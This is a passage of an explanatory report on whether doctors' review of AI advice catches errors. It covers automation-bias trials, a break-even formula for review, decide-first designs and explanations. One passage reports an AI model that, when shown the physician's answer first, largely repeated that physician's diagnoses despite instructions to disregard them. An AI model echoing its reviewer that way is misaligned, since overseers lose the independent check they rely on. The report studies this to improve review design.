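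These figures assume that wrong advice in some vignettes did not change how physicians handled the vignettes with sound advice. A physician who noticed an error may have distrusted the sound advice in the next vignette, in which case part of the loss came from the sound cases. Or the physician may have become more careful with every vignette, in which case the errors that still got through caused a loss of more than 28 points.

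The score doesn't directly measure how often physicians caught errors, because a physician who accepted the wrong disease could still earn points for sensible alternatives and next steps. The top diagnosis is a closer guide. The 22 physicians with flawed advice handled 132 cases, 66 of which contained a planted error. If they did as well as the other group on the 66 sound cases, their unadjusted results suggest, as a rough estimate, that they chose the wrong diagnosis in about 25 of the 66 flawed cases (38%) and the right one in the rest. With error-free advice, physicians chose the wrong diagnosis in 9.5% of cases.

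### The missing comparison groups

Both groups in this trial had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without it. If they would have scored 75% alone, then the three sound recommendations nearly made up for the three bad ones in the group that received errors, which scored 73.3%. If they would have scored 85% alone, the sound advice did not help and the errors caused the entire drop. The 2023 trial with hospital clinicians avoided this problem by measuring a baseline.

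The trial indicates that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, which is useful for a hospital to know. It does not show that training fails, because both groups had taken the training. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. Sánchez treats a finding from a trial that lacks the necessary comparison as a "signal", meaning a reason to investigate further.

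The study's high error rate also limits the result. For physicians in the second group, half of the vignettes were flawed, ten times the rate in the example hospital. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score by 28 points and 5% are wrong, the average loss over all cases is only 1.4 points. A small benefit in the other 95% of cases could easily offset that average loss, but the 50 patients with wrong recommendations would still bear the full loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of on-screen warnings by the same team, also used three flawed vignettes in six.

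The label "automation bias" is also questionable, because any inaccurate information might have this effect, whether it came from a person or a machine. A colleague's confident but mistaken opinion may also lead a physician to choose the wrong diagnosis, and that wouldn't be called automation bias. To answer this objection, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same errors attributed to a specialist.

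*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) suggests that the name might make little difference. It describes a newer, randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This supports the objection, although equal trust in advice overall does not prove that people catch errors from both sources equally often.

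The objection is a strong argument against the label "automation bias" but a weaker one against worrying that doctors will follow an assistant's wrong advice. A patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if the doctor would have followed the same advice from a colleague. An assistant can also repeat the same error across many patients. If it searches only the allergy field, for example, it can miss every allergy recorded only in a letter. The objection does matter for choosing a remedy. Teaching doctors how machines fail may help if the problem is too much trust in machines. But if doctors would follow any plausible advice, they need a way to check it against the patient's record, whoever gave it.

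### Radiologists and pathologists

Deliberate errors are easy to study in medical imaging, because the advice is often a single category or number. In an influential 2023 study, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale for breast cancer risk. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

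| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study did not measure how the radiologists rated the same images without suggestions. Some of the 12 images may have been harder, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

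*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans both with and without AI, a comparison the mammography study lacked. The readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is clearer evidence than the mammography study gave that the advice itself changed the answers. With only three readers at each level, though, it is weak evidence that very experienced readers are not swayed by wrong advice, especially given the mammography results.

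Seeded errors can be more or less convincing than a tool's real mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by using the real mistakes of a working AI model. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this without the model, then again two weeks later with its estimates on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

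Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of genetic test needs. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts switched to the model's side of this threshold. The model was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so the researchers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560).

That rate is easy to misread because the 560 assessments include those in which the model was right and could not have led anyone into an error. If the model was wrong on five of the 20 images, for example, it gave wrong advice in 140 assessments, and the 38 harmful changes were 27% of those. The choice of denominator also helps explain why other studies report far lower rates. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy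 in only 12 readings, or 0.2% of all assisted readings. By this measure, a tool that is rarely wrong will have a low rate even if pathologists follow all its mistakes.

The rounds were two weeks apart, and an expert's estimate of tumour cells can vary from day to day. Someone who first said 24% might later say 27% without any help. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful changes and some of the 29 helpful ones may have had nothing to do with the model.

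The same study shows how a reviewer can go wrong without fully accepting the advice. When the answer is a number, researchers often measure the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, this compromise looks reasonable but moves a correct estimate across the 25% threshold. The experts averaged 0.51 on a similar measure, compared with about 0.3 in earlier research on how people use advice. They gave the model's advice less weight when it was poor, but failed to disregard it.

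Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without it, at 19 in 280 assessments each. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points from the true figure with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such widely scattered results, that difference could be chance. The evidence is better that people rely on the tool more when rushed, since the average weight they gave its advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy day, when the pressure comes from waiting cases.

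On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the model than without it. But when the experts moved an estimate across the 25% threshold to the model's side, the change was more often harmful than helpful. A hospital that tracked only average error would conclude that the tool was an improvement, but it might not if it tracked which patients qualified for the genetic test.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

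Most of these trials make the reviewer choose an answer. In practice, a doctor can also admit to being unsure and order a test or call a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether wrong advice makes people less likely to admit they are unsure.

In five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could see advice from a language model that got such questions wrong almost every time. The researchers wanted unreliable advice because following a reliable tool would have been sensible. The model answered live in the first experiment, and participants in the other four saw prerecorded answers.

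Three of the experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
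| 1b | On request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically, with reminders of the payment | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, participants with AI gave right answers 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

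Payment helped somewhat. In the second and third experiments, people who could earn or lose money asked for advice about 4.5 to 4.9 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 times for those who couldn't. Payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments that used it, for example from 7% to 14% in the last one. Some people could evidently do better than the advice when they had a reason to try.

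But payment did little to get participants to say "I don't know" again. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the last experiment, participants who had AI and were offered payment were right about 14% of the time and declined about 7% of the time, so they must have been wrong on most of the rest. That works out to an average loss of roughly 40 cents over six questions, which they could have avoided by declining every time.

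Film trivia differs greatly from medicine, and a few cents are a weak incentive compared with a patient's safety or a professional reputation. The advice was also almost always wrong. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when a tool is usually right, as the hospital's assistant is. The researchers did not record whether the people who rejected the advice had looked for the answer elsewhere, so the experiments do not show how people successfully checked the advice.

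Even so, the result shows that trials miss something when they let reviewers only accept or reject advice. If a doctor would have called a specialist but approves the drug because the screen shows a confident answer, the trial records only a missed error. The hospital could add a third choice, such as "ask a specialist", and compare how often doctors choose it when the advice is right, when it is wrong and when there is none.

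## Deciding whether human review improves the result

Doctors who review the assistant's advice correct some of its errors but also make some of their own. A hospital can work out whether their review leaves fewer patients with the wrong drug once it knows how often they catch wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

### The break-even formula

Let e be the tool's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate and f their false override rate. Reviewers miss a share (1 − c) of the wrong recommendations and reject a share f of the right ones, so:

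Errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is simply e. Review therefore lowers it only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the errors that reviewers remove, and the right side is the errors they add. Suppose the hospital's doctors have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%. They stop 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and miss 30. They also reject 19 of the 950 right ones, so the total falls from 50 errors to 49. At five minutes a check, the doctors spend about 83 hours reviewing all 1,000 recommendations to reduce the total by one error.

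| Tool errors per 1,000 | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 50 | 70% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 50 | 40% | 1% | 30 | about 10 | about 40 |
| 20 | 40% | 2% | 12 | about 20 | about 32 |
| 10 | 100% | 2% | 0 | about 20 | about 20 |

The hospital's assistant gives 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so lowering the false override rate by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising the catch rate by 19 points.

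Review also becomes harder to justify as the tool improves. If doctors wrongly override 2% of the tool's correct advice, they must catch enough of its mistakes to offset the ones they add. That means catching 18% of its mistakes if the tool errs 10% of the time, 38% if it errs 5% of the time, and 98% if it errs 2% of the time. If it errs only 1% of the time, even doctors who catch every mistake raise the number of errors per 1,000 cases from 10 to about 20.

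*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) states that handing a set of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. In its environmental case study, the predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured point was between 90% and 95%. For example, a medical assistant that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time when a patient's record is incomplete. Doctors could then improve the result by reviewing those cases, even if reviewing every case would make it worse.

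### What replaces the rejected advice

The formula assumes that reviewers who override wrong advice always choose the right answer. That must be true when there are only two possible answers, but a doctor who rejects a wrong antibiotic can still choose another wrong one. If this happens in one of every five cases where doctors override wrong advice, the hospital's doctors correct 16 errors instead of 20. The total after review is then 53 errors, which is more than there would be without review.

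The formula also assumes that every override of right advice produces a wrong answer, which may make review look worse than it is. A doctor who rejects a suitable drug may well choose another suitable one. If that happens in half of the 19 false overrides, and doctors choose a suitable drug every time they override wrong advice, about 40 errors remain instead of 49.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each case had many possible answers, and five sepsis experts had rated all of them beforehand.

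Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendation would have been optimal in only 31.8%, so the physicians did much better than the tool alone would have. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the recommendation's influence was not significantly weaker when the advice was poor. But with poor advice they also often chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Wrong advice can evidently be close enough to the right answer to be useful, which a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show.

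The physicians may not have needed the tool. They made optimal choices 47.1% of the time without it and 56.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool was also weak on the kinds of cases they were given. When the researchers estimated its performance on 6,928 past patients, its recommendations did better overall than the treating clinicians' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in most kinds of complex case. A hospital that tested human review only on difficult cases could therefore conclude that review helps, and then apply it to routine cases where it does harm.

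### Weighing errors by harm and time

Counting errors treats a fatal reaction and a slightly inferior drug as equal. To correct this, multiply each side of the break-even condition by the harm of the errors on that side:

e × c × harm of a missed error > (1 − e) × f × harm of a false override

If a tool errs 2% of the time, and doctors catch 40% of its errors but wrongly override 2% of its correct advice, then in 1,000 cases they remove 8 errors and add about 20. Review therefore reduces total harm only if the errors they remove are more than about two and a half times as harmful as those they add. Suppose the tool's errors are missed allergies, and the doctors' false overrides put patients on a broader antibiotic than they need. If each missed allergy does 5 units of harm and each false override does 1, review reduces total harm from 100 units to about 80, even though the number of errors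 rises from 20 to about 32.

The benefit of review also depends on which errors doctors catch. Suppose 5 of the hospital's original 50 errors are severe, with a harm of 20 units each, and the other 45 errors and the 19 false overrides have a harm of 1 unit each. Without review, the total harm is 145 units. If doctors catch 20 minor errors and no severe ones, the total falls to 144. If they catch all 5 severe errors and 15 minor ones, it falls to 49, although the catch rate is 40% in both cases.

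Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for deciding when a person should check a field that software has read from a document. A check is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss from an error, is greater than the cost of the check. With a catch rate of 70%, the hospital's doctors reduce the chance of an error from 5% to 3.4%, so preventing one error takes about 63 checks, or five hours, on average. That time may be well spent if the error involves a dangerous drug, but not if it is in the wording of a routine letter. For the same reason, the paper rejects a single confidence threshold for all fields.

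### Rejecting right advice about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides all the numbers the formula needs. In the experiment, 240 people each saw 16 used-car listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price. An AI system had judged each price from both the photographs and the specifications, so the researchers call its advice multi-modal. Participants had to decide whether each price was reasonable or too high, and three car experts had already determined the right answers. Because there were only two options, anyone who rejected wrong advice was right, so the simple formula applies exactly.

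The researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their false override rate was therefore 20.8/75, or about 28%, and their catch rate was 9.7/25, or about 39%. Errors rose from 25% to 36.1%:

25% − 9.7% + 20.8% = 36.1%

Participants would have needed to catch 83% of the wrong advice to offset so many false overrides. At their actual catch and false-override rates, their review would have helped if the advice had been wrong more than about 42% of the time.

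Participants underrelied on the tool more often than they overrelied on it, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of trials and accepting wrong advice in 15.3%. They received no feedback, so they could not learn that the tool was more accurate than their own corrections. The experiment had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the advice made participants better or worse at judging prices.

The researchers also tested whether showing more information would help. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

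| Display | False override rate | Catch rate | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 28% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 23% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw the display with both additions made the most right decisions but caught the smallest share of wrong advice. Compared with participants who saw only the overall verdict, they accepted right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. They followed the advice more but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy was higher because the tool gave three right recommendations for every wrong one. If people had been more accurate than the tool, the same display could have lowered accuracy.

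The two separate verdicts were especially persuasive when they agreed. In those cases, showing them cut the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the researchers had made sure that the advice was wrong equally often whether the verdicts matched or conflicted. Both verdicts came from the same model, so the second only weakly confirmed the first.

Doctors may reject correct AI advice more or less often than people in other settings. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. But doctors also have reasons to accept advice they think is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon,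 BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst where an AI tool reports probable thyroid cancer. Overriding the tool means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool turns out to be right. A hospital therefore has to measure how often its own doctors override correct advice instead of relying on a rate from another setting.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

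Whether review helps depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. It distinguishes augmentation, where the combination beats people working alone, from synergy, where it beats both people alone and AI alone.

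To tell whether doctors' review improves an AI assistant's results, a hospital needs to compare the errors doctors make when using the assistant with the errors the assistant makes alone. Suppose the hospital's doctors made 100 errors in 1,000 cases without the assistant and 49 with it. The hospital could truthfully report that doctors with AI make about half as many errors. But if the assistant alone would have made 50, the doctors' review reduced the total by only one.

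On average, the 2024 analysis found augmentation but no synergy. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, however, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
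|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding whether to trust themselves or the tool. That would explain why people improved on the AI's answers about birds but made its answers about hotel reviews worse. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure this ability directly.

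The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on the much smaller number of experiments that also tested AI alone, and results varied widely. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the shortfall has evidently persisted with newer AI.

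Medical studies give similar but less certain results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI did not outperform AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies of language models. In two of them, clinicians with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians without one, but the plausible range for a new setting was from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain.

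Doctors may still have knowledge that could correct the AI. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from analytica-world, reports on a study of more than 2,100 vignettes in which doctors often knew the right diagnosis when AI models failed. But the researchers simulated the human–AI groups by combining separate diagnoses. A doctor who sees the AI's answer before giving their own may abandon a correct diagnosis.

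### Should a doctor still review everything?

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, in which Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues argue that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians, whether or not they use AI, at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They reason that AI already rivals or beats physicians at all five tasks, and that adding a person makes the result worse once AI alone is consistently better. They also expect physicians to lose skill as they rely on AI, which would lead them to catch a smaller share of its errors over time.

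According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians using it. In a trial with real patients described by Medical Economics, people who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But that trial had no group in which a physician checked each of the AI's doses, so it provides little evidence about whether review would have helped.

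Most of the other evidence comes from simulated cases. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Such a preference would be a reason to offer patients a doctor, but it does not show that the doctor's review makes the advice more accurate. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, raises the more serious objection that better scores on medical tasks do not always mean healthier patients. In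 a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Human review also needs evidence that it makes patients healthier.

A middle position is to choose the arrangement for each task according to who performs better. If the assistant clearly makes fewer errors than doctors on routine doses, the hospital could defer to it on those, and have doctors scrutinise its advice on complex infections if they are better at them. Where each is better at part of the work, they could divide it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work, although other differences between the experiments might explain this. The sepsis study suggests that the hospital would need separate figures for routine and complex cases, since an overall average would hide the difference.

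Review can serve purposes besides accuracy. A patient harmed by a drug, or an applicant refused a benefit, may want a person who can explain the decision, change it and answer for it. Where the law requires a reviewer, the deployer must have one regardless of the formula's result. But people do not always need someone to have approved a decision beforehand in order to contest it. A benefits office could name a responsible official and offer a prompt appeal without having that official approve every routine payment.

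Accountability can also go wrong if the reviewer has little chance of catching errors. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's similar warning that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. A catch rate measured at a well-staffed teaching hospital may therefore greatly overstate the rate at a hospital with fewer doctors.

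Rare fatal errors are another reason to keep a reviewer, because preventing one death could outweigh many unnecessary changes of antibiotic. This benefit depends on the reviewer noticing the error, and ordinary records may never show whether they would. An error that occurs once in 10,000 recommendations would reach the example hospital about once every ten months. The hospital would have to plant such an error in test cases to find out whether its doctors would catch it.

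## Designing the review step so that checking happens

If a hospital keeps doctors reviewing the AI's advice, the design of the review screen affects how many errors they catch. The designer decides whether doctors see the advice before or after making up their own minds, and what appears alongside the advice. Any change to the screen has to pass the same break-even test as review itself.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

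People's judgements tend to shift towards the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who sees the tool recommend amoxicillin before opening the patient's record may read the record only for signs that amoxicillin is suitable. There is little evidence that deciding before seeing the tool's recommendation leads to better decisions, although it should prevent anchoring.

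*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 given special instructions for working with doctors. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. The other 43 first worked out an answer using ordinary medical sources, then pasted it into the AI with the case, and could revise it afterwards. The system could also show both groups a comparison of the two opinions, with a critique of each diagnosis.

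| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The score without AI comes from the first answers of the physicians who decided before seeing the advice. The 3-point gap between these physicians and those who saw the AI's answer first could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16.

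That result favours showing the advice first, but only for a tool that is usually right. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores.

If reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's advice, a later comparison can reveal where the advice made it worse. Among physicians who did this, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the advice and fell in 12.

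The order can also affect the AI's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that when the physician went first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the instructions told the model to disregard the physician's answer. When the AI went first, the lists matched this closely only 3% of the time. Physicians who went first therefore often did not get an independent second opinion.

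A hospital can avoid this by having the assistant prepare its recommendation from the record alone and keep it hidden until the doctor has entered a decision. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) similarly suggests recording both judgements before either side sees the other's, but presents this as an untested idea.

Reviewers who look at a case a second time do not always check it again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) describes radiology residents who rated mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. Residents who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, and some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When residents changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which suggests that the AI had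 reassured them without making them recheck the mammograms.

Deciding first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added 57 seconds per case, though that difference could be due to chance. When six physicians who had not followed the instructions were excluded, it added 92 seconds. At 92 seconds each, the hospital's 1,000 recommendations would take doctors about 26 extra hours a month.

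### Forcing people to think

Asking for a decision first is a cognitive forcing function, something that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. Doctors used such methods long before language models, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an often-cited experiment.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image.

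| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points there should have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points. The overall score rose by only 1 point, which implies that forced thinking lowered scores by about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right.

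This estimate is rough, but it matters for a tool that is wrong less often. If the same changes held at the hospital, where 5% of the advice is wrong, doctors would decide correctly on about 10 more of the 50 wrong recommendations, but incorrectly on nearly 50 more of the 950 right ones.

The three ways of forcing people to think did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation works better than a 30-second wait. At 1,000 recommendations a month, the wait would add about eight hours.

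Participants rated the forced designs as more complex than the simple ones, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Across all the designs, participants did best when the advice was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its review screen based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think raised the share of fully correct answers (both the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

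Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgments, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The hospital could ask doctors to decide first whenever the assistant recommends a penicillin and the allergy field is empty. If that happened 60 times a month, the extra time would be about an hour and a half instead of 26 hours, and doctors would have less reason to resent the requirement.

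### Explanations and evidence

An explanation seems likely to help a reviewer, because a wrong answer should have a flaw in its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

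| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges show how the rates varied with whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to be due to chance.

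Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, which is true only in comparison with the list. Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain diagnosis partly because radiologists accepted more of the right advice, and partly because the model got one more of the 20 cases right. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but it remained in a statistical analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right. The rates for wrong advice rest on only four to seven cases per format.

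The list's poor result is more surprising, because listing possible diagnoses is standard medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. An assistant that offers several antibiotics may therefore make it harder to notice that none of them suits the patient.

Other experiments have found that explanations make people accept more advice whether it is right or wrong, much as the richer displays did for used-car prices. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI model. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants also accepted fewer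 wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty about it.

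| What participants saw | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance, but the drop in how many opened all the evidence could not. Some participants evidently read the explanation instead of the documents. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanation quoted the documents and made mismatches easier to spot. Since every group could open the evidence, the experiment does not show how much the evidence improved their decisions.

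It does show that people will look at evidence that is close at hand. Warren and colleagues note that the sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were on other websites, and participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time.

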